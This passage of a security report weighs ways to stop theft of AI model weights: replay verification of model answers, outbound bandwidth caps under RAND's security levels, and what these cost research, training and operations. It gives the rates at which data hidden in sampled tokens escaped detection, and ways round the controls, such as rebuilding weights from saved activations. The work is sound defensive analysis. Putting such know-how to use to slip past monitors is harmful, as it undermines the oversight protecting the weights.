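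| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0069 | 0% | 0.43 GB | 6.4 years | 232 days |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103 | 5.6% | 0.64 GB | 4.3 years | 155 days |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0304 | 0% | 1.9 GB | 526 days | 53 days |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0464 | 1.7% | 2.9 GB | 345 days | 34 days |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models. Their honest reruns differed in about 1.7 percent of tokens, compared with about 0.5 percent for the others, which gives a thief more room to hide data. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the architecture causes the difference. If it does, many of the largest models would be harder to defend, because they use the same architecture.

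A test of 250 answers is also very short compared with a real theft. At 0.0304 bits per token, a thief would send only about 265 bytes over those answers. A longer test might catch some of these leaks, but only if the thief causes events more often than the upper estimate of how often they happen in honest answers. With 125 answers, that estimate is 5.6 percent even if the event never happened in any of them. With 12,500 answers, it would fall to 0.06 percent. A company could easily collect that many, so its test might well be more sensitive than the published one.

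The guarantee against false alarms holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software stay the same as during calibration, and a commercial service may change some of these every week. A company that recalibrated weekly, allowing a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each time, could have up to about a 40 percent chance of at least one in a year. It could allow a smaller chance each week, but the test would then need more evidence to detect a theft. Running a separate test for every server or customer also multiplies the risk of a false alarm.

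Keeping the seed secret would do more than any of these adjustments, because the test quickly caught thieves who lacked it. The random choice would have to happen on a separate machine that the intruder doesn't control. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that the seed would stay secret if an intruder took over the whole server. Companies can also withhold the model's probabilities for each token from users, as Anthropic's public interface does. The accomplice in these experiments needed those probabilities to recover the data, so withholding them would stop the tested attacks, but a thief could still use a slower method that doesn't need them.

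### The leak that remains

Nobody has proved that the test will catch every theft. The proof about the answers limits how much data can pass unnoticed, and the running test limits false alarms. For a thief who knows the seed, replay verification therefore works like a tighter cap on one channel. The site can keep sending out 1 TB a day, an average of 93 Mbit/s, while a thief who wants to avoid an alarm gets only part of that. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the highest rate that escaped the test gives

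0.0304 × 500 billion / 8 = 1.9 billion bytes a day

or about 176 kbit/s. It was also the highest rate the researchers tried on that model, so a faster leak might have escaped too. The full terabyte would take 526 days, as in the table, and an effective 100 GB would take 53. RAND's SL4 example allows 50 GB a year for a model of this size, and the remaining leak is about 14 times that.

Sending fewer tokens would reduce this leak, but compressing the answers wouldn't, because the number of hidden bits depends on the number of tokens, not their size. If three quarters of the tokens are intermediate reasoning and stay inside the data centre, the leak falls to less than 0.5 GB a day, and stealing 100 GB takes about seven months. Shuffling the model's neurons every month would also help if the thief couldn't undo it, because even at the original rate, only 57 GB of matching pieces of the weights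 could leave between shuffles.

Unlike a slow cable, replay verification limits a thief only while the logs, the seeds and the trusted server remain sound, and only if somebody acts on an alarm. It also does little to protect small secrets, since at 1.9 GB a day a thief could copy out a 100 MB private adapter in 76 minutes. Backups, system logs and staff connections carry no model answers to rerun, so the company still has to cap or monitor them separately.

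## What caps and detectors cost research and operations

Staff send saved models, experimental data and logs out of a protected network, which adds to the traffic from model answers. Some of these files are larger than the model itself, and a cap limits how much can leave. RAND's SL3 quota allows each researcher 1 GB a month, and its SL5 limit allows everyone together 50 GB a month. A 10 Mbit/s link can carry about 3.2 TB a month, but a thief could also use it to take an effective 100 GB in 22 hours, so it suits only a company that can stop a theft within a day.

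The table applies these limits to common tasks. The evaluation has 100,000 questions with 2,000-token answers, and the logs come from 1,000 servers that each write 10 MB a day. These figures are illustrative assumptions. The last two rows extend published results for smaller or open models.

| Task | Outbound data | 1 GB a month | 50 GB a month | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from a bulk evaluation | Under 1 MB | Fits | Fits | Under 1 second |
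| Full answers from the same evaluation | 400 MB | Fits | Fits | 5 minutes |
| Internal activations, one layer, 1 million tokens | 16.4 GB | No | Fits | 3.6 hours |
| A month of debugging logs | 300 GB | No | No | 2.8 days |
| Internal activations, all 80 layers, 1 million tokens | 1.3 TB | No | No | 12 days |
| Copy of a model with a trillion 16-bit weights | 2 TB | No | No | 18.5 days |
| The same copy with its training state | 6 TB | No | No | 56 days |
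| 500 compressed weight updates to remote machines | 6.6 TB | No | No | 2 months |
| A month of training a small model at two sites | 9.7 TB | No | No | 3 months |

Text and scores fit easily, although a heavy user of the model could still run out. Rinberg's estimate of 5 GB a week for 20 safety researchers comes to about 1 GB each per month, which is RAND's whole quota. Evaluation data also grows quickly if researchers want more than the text. Saving the probability of every possible next token, with 100,000 possibilities at 2 bytes each, would increase the 400 MB of answers to 40 TB.

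Logs are hard to keep under a cap on outbound data because engineers often don't know in advance which lines they will need. A memory dump after a crash is harder still, because a dump from eight AI chips with 80 GB of memory apiece is 640 GB and may include the weights. Engineers therefore have to examine it inside the protected network.

Copying a model to another site is the hardest case, because the cap is meant to prevent that kind of transfer. A link fast enough to send the weights to a new data centre in a day would also let a thief steal them in a day. To continue training at the new site, the company must also send the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight. These bring the total to three times the size of the weights, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers.

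### A million tokens of activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model calculates while it processes a token. Interpretability researchers study them to find out how the model arrives at its answers. Suppose the model has 80 layers, each layer produces 8,192 numbers per token, and each number takes up 2 bytes:

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1.31 MB per token

A million tokens, about ten long books, then produce 1.31 TB of activations, while the text itself takes up only 2 MB. Under the SL5 limit, the activations would take 26 months to send, even if nobody else sent anything. One researcher's monthly quota would cover the activations for fewer than 800 tokens.

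Saving a single layer reduces the total to 16.4 GB, a third of the SL5 allowance. Researchers can reduce it further by running their analysis next to the model. A common tool converts each layer's activations into a few recognisable features, such as "this text is about chemistry". If the researcher keeps the 50 strongest features per token, at 6 bytes each, the million tokens take up 300 MB and fit into the quota. However, the researcher has to choose the tool in advance. Investigating an unexpected pattern in the features requires the raw activations, and training a new tool on a billion tokens takes 16.4 TB of them per layer.

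Raw activations can also reveal the weights. If a researcher saves the inputs and outputs of an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix, anyone who obtains 8,192 independent pairs can calculate the matrix. A reviewer who approves the export of these activations as "experimental data" may therefore be releasing part of the model.

### RAND's three working arrangements

RAND's three SL3 interfaces each restrict something different.

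| Arrangement | What researchers can do | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| A: reviewed functions | Use the model from their own computers | Any operation the security team hasn't approved |
| B: limited output | Run any code on a server with the weights | Large results |
| C: isolated room | Run any code and see unlimited results | Remote work, and taking data or devices out |

Arrangement A works well for people who only send text to the model, but less well for those who change how it works. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests giving trusted researchers two functions. One accepts the numbers that represent the input text and returns the output of the final layer. The other accepts gradients, which indicate how that output should change, and returns the matching gradients for the input. RAND warns that an engineer who can choose any loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors,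 can use it to extract the weights, so the security team has to check more than the function's purpose.

These two functions would also conflict with a cap at SL4. With 8,192 numbers in each direction, they return about 33 KB per token, so they would use up the example SL4 cap of 50 GB a year for a 1 TB model after 1.5 million tokens. The software that calls them would have to move inside the protected setup.

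Arrangement B suits experiments that need a lot of computation but produce a short result. It gives researchers more freedom than A, but they have to plan what to send out, and a careless print command can waste a month's quota. RAND wants extra software to prevent such accidents.

Arrangement C is the most flexible for the work, and RAND would open it to 50 people. RAND expects the room to cost more and be hard to scale. The arrangement also relies on people being unable to memorise or write down much data. RAND expects that making sure nobody carries a hidden device will become harder.

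Many current workflows, including those that use popular debugging and interpretability software, satisfy none of the three because they give full access to the weights. Researchers could still use such software in the isolated room, but someone would have to rewrite it for use elsewhere. RAND also doubts that popular machine learning platforms would pass a strict security review at SL4, because they depend on so many other programs. Securing them or building a replacement would take "a very significant effort". These are expert judgements, and RAND does not estimate how many hours researchers would lose.

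### Reinforcement learning on remote machines

In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, a program scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Companies often generate the answers on separate machines, which need the new weights after each update. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a training run across distant sites in which sending a 62 GB model took 14 minutes on average. At 10 Mbit/s, sending the same model would take almost 14 hours.

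About 99 percent of the weights look unchanged after an update because the model runs on a 16-bit format, which rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. For a weight of 0.01, the smallest visible change is about 0.00004, while a typical update is about 0.000003. The training software adds up these small changes in a more precise copy, and they show up in the 16-bit weights once their total is large enough. Until then, they don't have to be sent to the remote machines.

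Sending only the visible changes reduced an update for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 140 MB. With 50 seconds of computation between updates, a 200 Mbit/s link could then keep the chips busy 90 percent of the time, instead of the 20 Gbit/s link needed before. That is still 20 times as fast as 10 Mbit/s.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar savings, between 60- and 101-fold, for models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, the largest model is 1.34 TB. Even with a 101-fold saving, each update would be about 13 GB, so the SL5 limit would allow three updates a month. The paper's test on a smaller model ran for 500 steps.

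A small model's updates come much closer to fitting within the SL5 allowance. Miahi and Belilovsky's training runs had 400 steps, so at 140 MB per step the updates total 56 GB, barely more than the allowance. But the whole model is only 14 GB, so the allowance wouldn't prevent its theft.

Sparse updates also help a thief who already has an older version of the model. Earlier research that Miahi and Belilovsky cite found that a full round of reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30 percent of the parameters. A company whose base model has been stolen or published should therefore assume that a thief can get the improved version by taking much less data than the full model.

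The company can avoid most of this traffic by keeping the machines that generate answers next to the training machines and placing only the scoring programs outside. If each update uses 8,192 answers of 10,000 tokens, sending the text out takes 164 MB per update, or 82 GB for 500 updates, which is about an eightieth of the 6.6 TB. If the scoring programs are inside too, almost no data has to leave.

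### Training one model at several sites

A company may want to train a model across several data centres because no single site has enough chips or electricity. In ordinary training, the sites exchange gradients after every step. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. In the version by Douillard and colleagues, each site sends a twenty-fourth of the model per step and keeps training during the transfer.

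In simulations of training a model with 5 billion parameters, ordinary training required links of 9.5 to 391 Gbit/s, depending on the number of sites, the length of each step and how busy the chips had to be. The paper's method required 0.12 to 3.8 Gbit/s, or 0.03 to 0.94 Gbit/s with the changes rounded to 4 bits. The lowest figure, 30 Mbit/s, applies to two sites whose chips are calculating only half the time, and is still three times the 10 Mbit/s limit. If the traffic grew in proportion to the model, this figure would rise to 6 Gbit/s for a trillion parameters.

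In a real test, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips across the United States. Training ran about as fast as in a single data centre, while ordinary training over the same distances was more than 10 times slower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the links' speed at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, at least 200 times the limit.

*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a model with 107 billion parameters over slower connections of 1 Gbit/s, with communication compressed 1,000-fold. The compression comes from exchanging changes only every 125 steps, roughly halving the amount of data and rounding each number to 4 bits. If the original numbers had 16 bits, each exchange was about 27 GB. That is more than half the monthly SL5 allowance, and sending it would take six hours at 10 Mbit/s.

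*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested training at 100 and 200 Mbit/s. With standard DiLoCo at 100 Mbit/s, eight workers that exchanged changes to their weights every 500 steps spent 74 percent of their time calculating. At 10 Mbit/s, the exchanges would take ten times as long, and the share would fall to about 22 percent. Exchanging changes half as often would raise it to 36 percent, but in the test this made the model considerably worse at predicting text. The paper's method reduces waiting by letting pairs of workers average their weights without stopping the others.

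These results make training over ordinary internet connections practical, but those connections are still fast enough for a thief to steal the weights. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that under their limit, training across several sites "may prove infeasible". They leave the problem as an open question and ask for new approaches, giving one example that they call speculative: reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients once a day on encrypted disks.

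Disks can carry enough data between sites, but the delay is a problem. At 4 bytes per weight, the gradients of a trillion-parameter model take up 4 TB, so a courier who delivers them in 12 hours averages 740 Mbit/s. If each training step takes five minutes, every site completes 288 steps between daily exchanges, while Miahi and Belilovsky used eight steps in their largest comparison. Nobody knows whether the sites' copies of the model would diverge too much. The company would also have to pay for guards and couriers every day, and a late delivery could leave thousands of chips idle.

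### Moving the work instead of the data

Researchers can save the most bandwidth by running their software beside the weights. In the evaluation example, a grading program inside the enclave reduces the output from 400 MB to less than 1 MB. Redwood Research suggests that a company could even subsidise customers who place their own servers beside the model, if those customers use the model heavily and need to take little data out. It also suggests training the model in a separate data centre with stricter limits, then carrying the finished weights to the centre that serves users.

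Staff can control such software remotely if they use a text terminal. A terminal that sends 1 KB a second uses about 29 MB in an eight-hour day. At that rate, about 80 people working 21 days a month would use up the SL5 limit, leaving nothing for their results. A remote desktop at 2 Mbit/s uses 7.2 GB a day, so people who need to look at many charts would have to work on site.

The rule that enclave machines run only signed code also slows down ordinary programming. Someone looking for a bug may change a line 20 times in an afternoon. If testing and signing take ten minutes each time, that adds more than three hours of waiting. A company could reduce this wait by approving a flexible analysis tool once, but the more the tool can do, the harder it is to check for ways to leak weights.

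Summaries and shorter answers can hinder safety researchers, who may need the reasoning left inside the enclave to find out whether the model considered cheating. If the company stores that reasoning, researchers could search it inside the enclave and take out only the relevant passages.

### Analysts and interrupted jobs

A detector does not interrupt these tasks until it raises an alarm. The company then pays analysts to investigate, whether or not anyone is stealing anything. RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger, at SL3, and about 100 people at SL4. These figures cover all security work and come from expert advice, not measurements of how long alerts take to investigate.

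Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours. In the earlier example of scoring 1,000 servers every hour, 24 false alarms a day at ten minutes each would take four hours of analyst time. RAND's SL4 rule would be more expensive on a research cluster, because any unfamiliar behaviour raises an alert. If 200 researchers each start one new kind of job a week, and each investigation takes an hour, the company would need five full-time analysts for these alerts alone. The researchers would also lose time explaining what they were doing.

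Automatic blocking saves analysts' time but can stop legitimate work. In ordinary large-scale training, all machines wait for one another, so a blocked server can halt the whole job. If 10,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, an hour's pause costs $20,000, and one such pause a week costs about $1 million a year. The total is higher if the job has to repeat the work done since its last saved copy.

Methods for training across several sites could reduce the training time lost to false alarms within a single building. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. Ordinary training spent 58 percent of the time on useful work, even when it could continue without the failed machines. Splitting the chips into eight independent groups raised this to 88 percent. With the same arrangement, a false alarm would interrupt only one group, though this is an inference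 because the simulation covered hardware failures.

### Logs, privacy and retraining

Replay verification requires a site to log its prompts and answers. If output is 10 percent of all tokens, a site that sends out 1 TB of answers a day has to log about 10 TB a day. Keeping the logs for 30 days takes 300 TB of storage, which a company with a large data centre can afford.

Logging puts customers' privacy at risk. Their prompts may contain medical records, unpublished research or source code, and some customers will use a service only if it deletes such data immediately. A central log is also an attractive target for thieves who have no interest in the weights. The gateway could reduce the risk by secretly selecting a sample to keep after each answer has left, and deleting the rest. The company would then have less evidence to examine after an alarm, and would have to trust that the gateway's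 selection was fair.

Employees lose some privacy too. RAND's SL4 programme includes monitoring employees who have direct access to the weights, and even at SL3 RAND recommends extensive background screening every six months for anyone with access to sensitive systems. This may make hiring harder, but RAND does not estimate by how much.

Retraining a simple traffic detector takes little computing power, because a month of hourly totals from 1,000 servers is only 720,000 numbers. Most of the effort goes into checking that the new baseline doesn't include a theft. If 2 percent of the servers change their behaviour each month and each takes an hour to check, the checking takes 20 hours a month. In a research cluster of the same size where half the servers change, it would take 500 hours.

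### The computing cost of replay

Reading a logged answer is three to five times faster than writing it, but a replay saves less than that overall, because the original server also read the prompt in a single pass. Suppose a request has nine prompt tokens for each answer token, and reading a token takes one unit of compute while writing one takes four. The original request takes 13 units per answer token (9 + 4) and the replay takes 10 (9 + 1), so replaying every request would increase compute use by 77 percent.

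Checking a sample of messages takes far less computing than checking all of them. Rinberg and colleagues analysed how much traffic a company must check to include at least 1,000 malicious messages. The amount depends mainly on the share of messages that are malicious. If a site sends 500 million answers a day and 1 percent contain stolen data, checking one in 5,000 should include about 1,000 of these each day. The checks increase the computing needed by about 0.015 percent, or 15 chips at a site with 100,000.

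Maintaining the trusted server probably costs more than running it. The server needs its own secure software, a way to receive each new version of the weights, and enough chips to hold the whole model. The security team also has to investigate serious mismatches. Some of these investigations would be worth doing anyway, because the same mismatches can reveal faulty hardware and software bugs that affect customers.

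### Who bears the costs

The costs fall on different people, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

| Cost | Best evidence | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Slower training across sites | Tests and simulations, mostly of models far smaller than frontier models | Training teams, and the company through idle chips |
| Waiting for approved tools and code | Expert opinion from RAND | Researchers and the engineers who rebuild their tools |
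| Investigating alerts | RAND's staffing advice and illustrative calculations | The security team, and researchers who have to explain their work |
| Jobs stopped by false alarms | Illustrative calculations | Training teams and customers |
| Storing prompts and answers | The logging requirement itself, without a measured cost | Customers |
| Rerunning answers | Measured speeds, combined with assumptions about traffic | The company |

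The most important unknown is how much research a strict cap would prevent. Before imposing a cap, a company could estimate this by metering each project's outbound data for a few months and asking teams that exceed the proposed limit to try doing the same work within it. The trial should include unfinished and abandoned experiments, because a researcher who expects a week's delay may never ask for the data.
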